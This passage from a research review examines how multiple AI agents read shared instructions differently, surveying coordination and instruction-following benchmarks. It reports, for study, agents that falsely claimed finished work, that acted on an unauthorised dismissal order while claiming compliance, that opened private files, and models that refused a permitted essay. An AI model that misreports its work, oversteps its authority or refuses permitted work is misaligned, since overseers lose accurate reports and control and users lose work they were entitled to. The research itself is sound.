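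On a smaller set of 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If the agents succeeded independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 83% (the square root of 0.686), which predicts about 57% success for three agents and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so the agents seem to have made each other's work harder, although 46 tasks are too few to be sure by how much.

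The two agents in a CooperBench task have different instructions, so a pair can fail without conflicting readings. But they share the aim of producing one program in which both features work, and they can have different ideas of what that program should look like.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find out why pairs broke down, and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In one run, Agent A announced that it would use a function from Agent B, B said where it would put its code, and A then worked as though B's code would not exist.
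- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One reported, with a tick beside the line, that it had added two settings to a component. The merged program contained only one of them.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both went ahead on their own assumptions.

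With only 50 runs, the order of the three groups could easily change in another sample. Conflicting readings could also cause failures in any of the groups. For example, if one agent takes "I'll handle the error messages" to mean writing the text, and its partner thinks it includes displaying the messages, the first agent will appear to have broken a promise.

Khatua and colleagues had a language model label the visible symptoms in the full set of failures, and its labels matched human ones in 48 of 50 checks. The model could record a coordination failure only if the agents' messages contained evidence of one. Otherwise, it had to attribute the failure to one agent's code. This rule prevents guesswork, but two agents who never notice that they understand something differently won't write about it, so many such conflicts would be labeled as coding errors.

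### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

Messages did seem to help the agents avoid conflicting edits. Merge conflicts (overlapping edits that the software cannot combine by itself) occurred in 29.4% of runs when one agent sent a plan in the first message, compared with 51.5% when neither did. The difference appeared in seven of eight bands of task difficulty. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. This is only a correlation, and a more capable model might both plan earlier and produce fewer conflicts, so telling agents to plan first may bring a smaller gain than this difference suggests.

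Fewer merge conflicts did not lead to more working programs. GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28% of the time whether or not they could send messages, and none of the five models did significantly better with messaging. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing where to edit) from semantic coordination (agreeing what the code should do).

One case involves Jinja, a tool that programmers use to generate web pages. Jinja can group items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. The other had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the same few lines of code.

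The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. The first agent mentioned that grouping should ignore capitalization by default, as Jinja's existing sort function does, but the two never confirmed this. The second agent then added both options to its own version to avoid a merge conflict, and reported the opposite default, which treats "CA" and "ca" as separate cities. Khatua and colleagues think a single message giving the exact default and the reason for it would have prevented the failure.

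The same thing could happen with the support backlog. A and B might agree that A will take tickets 1 to 200 and B the rest. Because they would never work on the same ticket, their conflict would stay hidden, but the total they report would still mix closed tickets with confirmed solutions.

The experiment's prompt may have encouraged the agents to focus on where they were editing. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and to share exact files and line ranges, but none to agree on defaults or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but the changes they describe were mostly about line ranges, markers in the code and status updates. An instruction to agree on what the code should do might have helped more.

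### Results from newer models

Later results suggest that the gap between one agent and two depends heavily on how the team is set up. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published scores for GPT-5.5, which completed 56% of the tasks alone and 51% as a pair, a much smaller drop than GPT-5's. But the two agents in a pair could now see each other's code in a shared repository, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

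Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad did better than single agents, with a 61% success rate. On a sample of about 50 tasks, removing the notepad reduced successes from 31 to 15, and removing the task list reduced them to 20. Shared written records therefore seem to matter a good deal.

Access to each other's code caused a new problem for the pairs without a lead. In 32% of them, the agents copied from each other until both had the same version, which contained only one of the two features. An overseer who compared the two versions would have found no differences.

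*Relic* (2026) reports a larger loss for Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent completed 26 of 47 tasks, while an ordinary pair completed 13. A pair organised by the Relic system, which has no permanent lead, completed 28.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents ParallACT, a test in which conflicts are harder to avoid. It includes 85 pairs of requests that the paper calls contradictory. Each request has a correct solution, but the two solutions fail when combined. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Each agent replaces the same sorting command with its own version. One command could satisfy both developers, but someone has to design it with both requests in mind.

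Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of these pairs when one agent received both requests, but 16% when two agents received one request each and did not know about each other. Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request, so checking either one alone would not have revealed the problem. On another 70 pairs, in which the two pieces of work only needed a common interface, success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two.

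Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference. Letting them message each other recovered only a small part of the loss and increased the cost. Their messages were often about the right subjects, but some agents read messages late or not at all, and some agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Taking turns, so that each agent started from the other's finished work, worked about half the time.

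| Test | Model | One agent, both tasks | Two agents, one task each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, 652 tasks | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| CooperBench, 652 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| CooperBench, 47 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% |
| CooperBench, about 650 tasks, shared repository | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% |
| ParallACT, contradictory | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| ParallACT, common interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |

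The rows are not directly comparable, partly because the CooperBench pairs could send messages or see each other's code, while the ParallACT pairs in the table worked without any contact.

More capable models will not solve every problem of this kind. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to adapt to a change elsewhere in the project. When their context did not mention the change, a frontier model, a small model and a model from a second company all scored 0. When they received a plan that mentioned it, the frontier models scored 1.00 and the small model scored 0.60. The frontier models could already do the work, but they lacked a fact they could not infer.

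### The same words with different meanings

The coding tests give each agent a different request. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a shared instruction by giving two agents the same goal and rules. The agents had to find a route through a 36-square maze and agree on every move. Each received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The rules did not say how to describe a position.

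The researchers tested 32 models. As a baseline, they gave a single agent both partial maps. Almost every model did worse when it worked with a copy of itself than when it worked alone. Both copies had the same abilities, and the two maps held the same information, so the drop in performance came mainly from communication between the agents.

In a conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent wrote positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second wrote them as (column, row). Both called the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5), which are the same in either order, so nothing seemed wrong.

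The second agent's map had a wall in row 2, column 1, directly below the start. It reported this as a wall at (1, 2). The first agent took (1, 2) to mean the square to the right of the start, which its own map showed as open. It accepted that the square was a wall without asking about the contradiction, and apologised for suggesting it. The two then agreed to move down to (2, 1), where the wall actually was.

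Every message in this exchange was polite, and the agents agreed at the end. The only visible clue was that the second agent's statement contradicted the first agent's map. If the goal had been in row 5, column 6, the mismatch would have appeared as soon as the agents compared the goal's position. Pitre and colleagues likewise list agreeing too early among the failures of agents that debate each other.

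In the maze experiment, a weaker model did much better when a stronger one handled the first few turns than when the weaker model worked from the start. One plausible reason is that the early turns settle what the words and coordinates mean. This fits the CooperBench finding about plans in the first message. The models in the maze experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are no longer recent.

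### When instructions change on the way

In a team with a lead agent, differences in interpretation can arise before the other agents begin work. Anthropic's lead agent, for example, sent subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without dividing up the subject. In 2025, Anthropic addressed this by having the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how often vague delegation causes outright conflict.

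*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which the agents worked for different principals. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, and could communicate with the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The paper identifies 20 failure modes, a few of which matter to any team whose agents have separate contexts.

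One of these modes, called scope distortion, occurs when an agent changes the principal's limits while delegating part of a task. It may leave out a price ceiling or widen what an approval covers. If Agent A asked a helper to "close the silent tickets" but left out "without upsetting customers", the helper would follow its instruction correctly and still act against the head of support's wishes.

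Conflicting readings also appear as inconsistent records. In some scenarios, agents filed conflicting accounts of the same event or deal. In others, a single agent gave one answer in its written explanation and a different one in the form that other systems would use. An agent could also report confidently that a document was missing when a colleague it had never contacted had it. Successful agents sometimes compared their records line by line before filing them.

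Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against the source. If Agent C told the others that the backlog was clear, they would probably believe it. Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on whether the task instructions mentioned that someone else had the missing material. A score for the finished task could also hide the problem, so the researchers recommend judging each agent separately against what its own principal wanted.

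Some of these scenarios involved competitors or an agent told to conceal something, which makes deception more likely than in a team that serves one organisation. The study is therefore more useful for learning what to look for than for estimating how often it will happen.

### Signs in a trace

The following signs suggest that agents may have read an instruction in conflicting ways. Each sign can have another cause, such as a software fault or a missing file, so the overseer should try to find the word or omission that led the agents to read the instruction differently.

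- Two agents repeatedly reverse each other's changes to the same item, and both record the changes as progress.
- An agent accepts a colleague's statement that contradicts its own data and does not ask why they differ, as in the maze.
- The agents agree on who will handle which files or tickets but never discuss values, defaults or what counts as finished.
- Each agent's work passes its own checks, but the combined result fails.
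- One agent asks which of two approaches to take, nobody answers, and both agents continue.
- The message from a lead agent omits or changes a limit in the principal's instruction.
- Two agents report the same task as complete but count different things, or an agent's written summary does not match the status it entered in the system.

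## What instruction-following tests measure and what they miss

Instruction-following tests measure how often a model follows the instructions in a prompt. High scores provide little evidence that agents will carry out a shared instruction in compatible ways. Most of the tests give one model an instruction with one right answer, and their designers deliberately leave out wording that a sensible reader could interpret in two ways.

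### One model and one answer key

The usual test design dates from IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). IFEval has 541 prompts, each combining a request for a short text with one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

IFEval's two main scores are the share of constraints a model meets and the share of prompts in which it meets every constraint. If a model meets two of a prompt's three constraints, the first score counts two out of three and the second counts a failure. In 2023, GPT-4 met 84% of the constraints and met every constraint in 77% of the prompts.

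Even simple constraints can be ambiguous. If a prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", the model may put that line in bold, and the formatting marks will make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score, for which the program also checks versions of the answer without such marks. They left out harder cases, such as "write with a funny tone", because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

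### Newer tests and current scores

Frontier models now score close to 100% on IFEval, so researchers have built harder tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which uses constraints that models are less likely to have been trained on, such as a ban on consecutive words that start with the same letter. It found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar constraints. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that Grok 4.20 had the top score, 82.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them ranked near the top of a broader index of ability.

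*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the constraints over a conversation and scores only the final answer. A program checks constraints on form in one half of the test, and language models judge less exact requirements in the other, such as whether the answer keeps the persona of a tour guide. In the half checked by program, no model met every constraint on more than 48.4% of the tasks.

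*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on workplace tasks in simulated companies with email, calendars and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked about 13 criteria per task, including whether the agent had done anything the handbook forbids. The best agent met every criterion in 36.2% of its runs.

| Test | Task | Best score for meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|
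| IFEval | One prompt | Close to 100% |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar constraints on form | 82.9% (Grok 4.20) |
| ComplexIF, form | Conversation of 4–10 user turns | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ComplexIF, judged requirements | Conversation of 1–10 user turns | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| HANDBOOK.md | Office work under a long handbook | 36.2% (Claude Fable 5) |

The scores come from different months and different sets of models, so they don't rank the models against each other.

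The ComplexIF results matter to an overseer who hopes to prevent conflicts by writing longer instructions. In the judged half, models met every requirement on 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but on only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. The longer tasks gave them more chances to miss a requirement, though they did not get much worse at any single one. If an agent meets each of seven requirements 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will meet all seven less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Adding a rule for every fork would therefore make an agent more likely to miss at least one, so it makes sense to start with the forks that could do harm.

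Forgetting was less of a problem. Models met constraints given in the first turn about as often as those given in the last, although *SEQUOR* (2026) found that accuracy falls in much longer conversations.

The failures in HANDBOOK.md are closer to what an overseer might see. In one task, the handbook lets only two named people authorise a dismissal. When a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. Nearly every failed run also ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. So if two agents on a team treat the same case differently, one of them may simply have missed a rule in a long handbook.

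### Full marks for two agents in conflict

Suppose the head of support adds three written constraints to the backlog instruction. Agents must leave a note on every ticket they change, send no customer more than one message, and post a total in under 50 words by 5 p.m. on Friday.

| Constraint | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Note on every changed ticket | Notes on the 90 tickets it closed | Notes on the 90 tickets it reopened |
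| At most one message per customer | None sent | One sent to each |
| Total by Friday, under 50 words | "90 cleared" | "None cleared, 90 awaiting confirmation" |

Both agents score three out of three, even though B has undone everything A did. The three constraints don't depend on what "cleared" means, so a program that checks only those constraints won't detect the problem.

The designer could add a fourth check for whether the tickets are cleared, but would first have to choose a definition of "cleared". The score would then measure whether an agent shares the designer's reading, which may differ from the principal's.

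Test designers therefore avoid such words. *OctoBench* (2026), a test for programming agents, includes only requests that can be broken into requirements a judge can check without subjective standards of quality. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which removes most tasks with contradictory constraints.

Pairs of judges in ComplexIF still disagreed on 4–6% of the individual requirements. Each judge passed about 90% of the answers, so much of their agreement could be chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Some of the disagreement may come from judges who read a requirement differently. If so, the scoring is mildly affected by the same conflicting readings that the test doesn't measure.

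### Tasks with parts blurred or removed

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces unclear wording. It adapts 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and scheduling meetings, and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six blur or remove the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints.

In one task, the complete version tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit a single number. The version with a blurred goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with no goal gives only the file's location and the access rules.

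The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. Each pairing attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and kept to the original constraints, including any the researchers had removed from its instructions.

| Version | Success | Estimated success with clarification |
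|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | — |
| Goal blurred | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context blurred | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints blurred | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Blurring the goal lowered the success rate by about 52 percentage points, and removing it lowered the rate by 64. These drops mostly show how rarely agents arrive at one particular meaning when the instruction allows several, not that the agents worked badly. An agent that responded to "a suitable summary" with a good paragraph about the file would count as a failure, because the hidden answer was a number. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask would also fail, because nobody replied.

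The zero for missing constraints needs even more careful interpretation. In the scheduling task, the researchers removed a ban on opening certain private files and added advice to use any validation material that "appears useful". They also removed the warnings about the private files from the tool descriptions, so an agent that opened those files was following its instructions as written.

The similarity between the agents is more useful to an overseer. More than 95% of the runs without constraints broke a hidden rule, and no pairing of model and harness ever succeeded. A team of these agents would probably have shared the mistaken belief that they were allowed to use the private files.

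#### What the clarification estimates assume

Huang and colleagues calculated the clarification figures by taking each run in which an agent asked a question and replacing its result with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. Suppose 12 of 100 runs succeed, and another 30 fail after the agent asks a question. If the same agent succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions, those 30 runs would count as 24 successes, and the estimated success rate would rise from 12% to 36%.

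The method assumes that the principal's reply supplies everything missing, but a real reply might answer only the question. It also doesn't help agents that never ask, which is the main reason the estimates barely improve for constraints. An agent may notice that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a ban it doesn't know exists.

#### Differences between harnesses

The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, but in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Agents in Codex succeeded slightly more often than those in NullClaw (22.2% against 19.9%), but agents in NullClaw lead by 6.4 points when the estimated gains from clarification are included.

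No harness was best for every model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. Two agents on a team can therefore respond differently to an unclear instruction even if they run the same model. An overseer comparing agents should record the harness as well as the model.

Good results on complete instructions also did not carry over to incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest average success rates with incomplete ones. Results also varied between runs of the same agent on the same instruction. With incomplete instructions, agents in Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts in 36.1% of cases, but in all three attempts in only 9.7%, so about a quarter of cases had both successes and failures.

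AM-Bench comes closer to the overseer's problem than the other tests of single agents, but it compares each agent with a hidden answer, not with another agent. In the file task, one agent might submit a line count and another a paragraph, both reasonable summaries. Whether they conflict depends on whether both agents write to the same file.

### Planted contradictions

An instruction can also make two demands that can't both be met. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserts contradictions of this kind into 100 writing and planning tasks. One prompt requires an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten.

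When the researchers asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, strong models usually got it right. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. F1 combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67% if half the instructions contained conflicts, so the two models' lead over a useless detector is smaller than it may seem.

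The models were much less likely to mention a conflict when they simply had to do the task. When the instruction contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered directly 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed conflicts most often, but only in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution and explaining it in 9%.

He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to check for conflicts first. GPT-4o then asked about 96% of the instructions with one contradiction, up from 1%, but it also asked about 40% of those with none. These are old models, and newer ones may balance the two better. Still, an overseer who adds a general order to report conflicts should expect some false alarms and try it on a few clear instructions first.

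He and colleagues found that when models did not mention the contradiction, they were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later. If a lead agent rewrites an instruction for its teammates, two of them might receive the same two demands in different orders and each follow a different one, though the study did not test teams.

Contradictions are easier to score than forks because no answer can satisfy both demands. To keep the scoring unambiguous, the annotators rewrote any conflict that depended on interpretation. Their example is an email that must have 150 to 200 words and must also be "brief". One agent might consider 150 words brief while another cuts the email to 60. An overseer would most want to test this kind of case, but the annotators removed it. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) also gives an agent mutually exclusive instructions, and its designers made sure that no option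 was more sensible than the others. The result shows which instruction the agent follows, but not how it would interpret a single unclear one.

### Agent teams with conflicting orders

*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in teams. Each agent has a system instruction that sets its role and takes priority over any user instruction, which may contradict it. For example, the system instruction might require the agent to ask questions when a request is vague, while the user instruction forbids questions.

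A language model scores each agent from 1 to 5 on four points: whether its work serves the goal, whether it stays in its role, whether it keeps to what it can know, and whether it obeys its constraints. The average is the agent's role-adherence score. The averages ranged from 1.81 to 3.70 across four ways of organising a team, two small models and four sets of exam questions.

The researchers then compared the model's attention patterns on matched inputs with and without a contradiction, to find which parts of the model respond most to a conflict. The largest changes were in the middle layers. Training only those layers raised the role-adherence score in 31 of 32 comparisons. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The largest gain was on medical questions, where one team's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 34.8%. Two other results fell slightly.

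This training could help agents remember which instruction takes priority, but it would not have helped A and B. They received the same instruction from the same person, and neither reading of "cleared" outranks the other. Both could get the highest score for staying in role, since a ticket manager may well close silent tickets and a customer advocate may well reopen them. Following their roles more closely could even make the conflict worse.

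The models in the study have 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. The exam questions have fixed answers, so the results don't show how teams handle an open-ended instruction.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with one underspecified instruction and a list of the points where readings of it could diverge. Several agents would receive the same wording but have different roles, tools or background information. Each agent would state its reading before seeing the others' work, and the researchers would record what it then did. Finally, someone would check whether the readings are compatible.

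The last step differs most from existing tests because it has no single answer key. The assessor has to decide whether all the readings can be carried out and reported as done together. In the support example, they can't if the 90 customers stay silent, because A requires those tickets to be closed and B requires the customers' confirmation.

Checking agents in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose three agents each plan to use 20 hours of a technician's time, and the technician has 50. Any two of the plans fit, but all three would take 60 hours.

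The test would also need a comparison, since agents sometimes clash for reasons unrelated to the wording. The simplest is to run the same team on a version of the instruction without the ambiguity. If agents clashed in 40 of 100 runs with the original wording and in 10 of 100 after the principal defined "cleared", the unclear word would account for roughly 30 of the 40 clashes. The other 10 might come from mistakes, missing facts or an ambiguity nobody had listed. Running each version several times would help distinguish a consistent reading from chance.

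A search in December 2026 found no published benchmark that combines these parts, although AI companies may have private ones. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest, with 600 office and computing tasks in which other agents' messages contradict each other or the true state of the system. The best model in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed 28.7% of them. But the benchmark tests only one agent at a time, the instruction warns that agent about the contradiction, and the files contain a fact that resolves it. When agents disagree about the meaning of a word such as "cleared", there is no such fact to find.

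Other recent tests cover some of the remaining parts. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents act at the same time without contact, and *AgentWorld* (2026) measures whether teams complete long tasks together, but neither examines how agents interpret an unclear instruction. Sinishaw and colleagues measured agreement between separate agents on a fully described task. Al-Masri gave different models the same request and compared their answers, but did not give them different roles or check whether the answers could coexist.

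Researchers could build much of a direct test from existing material. AM-Bench pairs each blurred instruction with a complete version, and CooperBench combines two agents' work and checks whether it still runs. Listing the defensible readings would be harder, because people would have to write a list for every task and might disagree about which readings belong on it.

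## Testing the instruction before agents receive it

An overseer can find many conflicting readings of an instruction before any agent starts work. The basic method is to give the instruction to several people or language models who will not carry it out, have them interpret it separately, and see where their readings differ.

Models do poorly when asked directly whether an instruction is ambiguous, though this is the simpler test. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed models clear and ambiguous versions of the same programming tasks and asked whether each was ambiguous. Only about half of the versions the models flagged were ambiguous, roughly the same share as if they had flagged every version. The study used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and newer ones may do better. Still, an overseer learns more from readers who have to apply the instruction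 to something.

### The ambiguity poll

In *Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a chapter from their book on requirements, Gause and Weinberg measure ambiguity by asking each reader for a number that depends on how they interpret the requirement, then dividing the highest answer by the lowest. They gave roughly a thousand people the requirement "Design a transportation device", allowed them one minute to think of a solution, and asked what it would cost to manufacture. The estimates ran from $10 to $1.5 billion, a ratio of 150 million to 1 (the chapter misprints it as 1.5 billion to 1). They also asked large groups to draw a pencil line of a stated length, width and position, and everyone drew almost the same line.

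The poll also helped with a real decision at a manufacturer that was considering an automated system for catalogue requests. Its president had heard cost estimates from "moderately inexpensive" to "moderately expensive". Fourteen qualified people then each wrote down a figure, and the figures ranged from $15,000 to $3 million. After seeing this 200-to-1 ratio, the president halted the study until someone produced a clearer requirement.

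"Moderately expensive" could have covered most of those figures. A paraphrase can hide differences in the same way, by replacing one vague word with another. In the support example, all three agents might accept "deal with the open tickets this week and keep customers happy" as a paraphrase. To give a number, however, a reader has to choose a meaning and apply it.

Suppose three readers of that instruction estimate how many hours of work it requires. They all assume 15 minutes to solve a ticket, 3 minutes to send a first reply and 1 minute to close a ticket without solving it.

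| Reading of "cleared" | Calculation | Hours of work | Silent tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (A) | 310 solved, 90 simply closed | 79 | 90 |
| Customer confirms (B) | 400 solved | 100 | 0 |
| First reply sent (C) | 400 replies | 20 | 0 |

C stands out when the hours are compared, with a ratio of 5 to 1 between B and C. But A and B, the two that would undo each other's work, are only 21 hours apart. Asking how many silent tickets will be closed reveals that conflict but doesn't separate B from C, so it makes sense to ask for more than one number. Gause and Weinberg suggest development time, the number of distinct parts and the earliest delivery date, among others. When an answer can be zero, as it can here, the overseer should compare differences because the ratio is undefined.

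Estimates can also vary for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Two readers may both take "cleared" to mean a first reply, but if one expects a reply to take 3 minutes and the other 6, they will answer 20 and 40 hours. The overseer can reduce this problem by giving every reader the same facts and asking for the calculation as well as the result. Running the same poll on a clear instruction shows how much estimates vary even when readers agree on the meaning. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest depends only on those two answers, and a thousand people will usually include more extreme guesses than 14 will, so ratios from groups of different sizes are not comparable.

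When the results vary widely, the overseer has to find the cause. Another chapter, which the book's publisher, Dorset House, has put online, describes three causes: missing requirements, ambiguous words, and ideas that readers add themselves. Its example is a request for a means of protecting a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a castle and a space station would all satisfy this request. It doesn't mention materials, and "small" could mean almost any number. Many readers also assume that the answer must be a structure, although the request doesn't use that word.

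Gause and Weinberg draw on their consulting experience rather than a controlled comparison, so the evidence that the poll exposes disagreement is stronger than the evidence that it predicts failure.

### Twelve models as readers

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with models on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They were looking for weak points in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other, and collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%.

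For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes a given value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers then used a model to match every answer to a point on that scale, because models tend to give unreliable scores when asked for a number directly. For the same reason, an overseer who polls models should ask for a count or a calculation rather than a rating.

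Each request has a set of scores for each of its two values, and Zhang and colleagues define disagreement as the larger of the two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

A standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores counted as high disagreement. If six models score a request 2 and the other six score it 5, the standard deviation is 1.5. If eleven score it 5 and one scores it 2, the standard deviation is 0.83, and the request falls below the threshold. One agent with an unusual reading can still damage a team's work, so an overseer should also look at the largest gap between any two models' scores.

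Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three models acted as judges, including o3, which was also being tested. A response failed if most of the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. All five models failed in 1.1% of 1,000 random scenarios, compared with 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When the researchers examined such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had no clear meaning. For example, one user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges faulted both for failing to be objective.

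A problem in the text is therefore more likely when models disagree strongly, but at least one model still passed in about 95% of those scenarios. All five passed in 17.9% of them, although their answers differed considerably. For example, when asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused while others also suggested safer options, and the specification allowed both. Models can also agree and still fail. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues say this refusal violates the specification's principle about presenting any point of view.

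The judges also had trouble applying the text consistently. Their kappa was only 0.42, and any two of them agreed on 68–77% of responses. In one case, a model described how a bank might assess loans. One judge accepted this as an educational example, while another objected that regulated financial advice needs a disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues found that most such disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights. Disagreement among models used to check compliance can therefore reveal an ambiguity that the original readers missed.

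### Rewriting a rule or fixing how to read it

Once a poll has found a disputed rule, the overseer can change the text or tell readers how to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches. They are borrowed from law, where legislators and agencies rewrite vague statutes and judges follow conventions for interpreting them.

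They gave several interpreters the same rule and the same conversation, and asked whether the model's response complied. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters that reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if the interpreters are unanimous and 1 if they split evenly. If three of twelve dissent, D is about 0.81.

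Five open models applied 56 rules, adapted from an early version of Claude's constitution, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

The researchers then told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy. They tried 12 strategies, including keeping narrowly to the words and reading the rule broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models usually disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. An overseer who adds "read this instruction literally" should therefore test whether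 it reduces disagreement about that particular instruction.

Rewriting had a larger effect. One model acted as twelve interpreters, each with a different strategy. Another proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. Average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
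|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

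The first three revisions turn a duty into a less demanding prohibition, which probably explains much of the improvement in agreement among interpreters. A cake recipe doesn't promote torture, so almost everyone would agree that it meets the revised rule. It is much less clear whether the recipe "opposes" torture, as the original rule required. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that consistent interpretation does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended.

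The same could happen with the support backlog. Agents would agree almost perfectly on what "Mark every open ticket as closed by Friday" means, but the instruction would be wrong if the head of support wanted the problems solved. A model can propose clearer wordings, but the principal has to choose between their meanings.

### Comparing programs written from one specification

Software engineers can also test a text by having models write several programs from it, then running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, which is called *differential testing*. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) treats any difference as proof that at least one program has a bug. But if the text is ambiguous, both programs may be correct, and the fault may be in the text.

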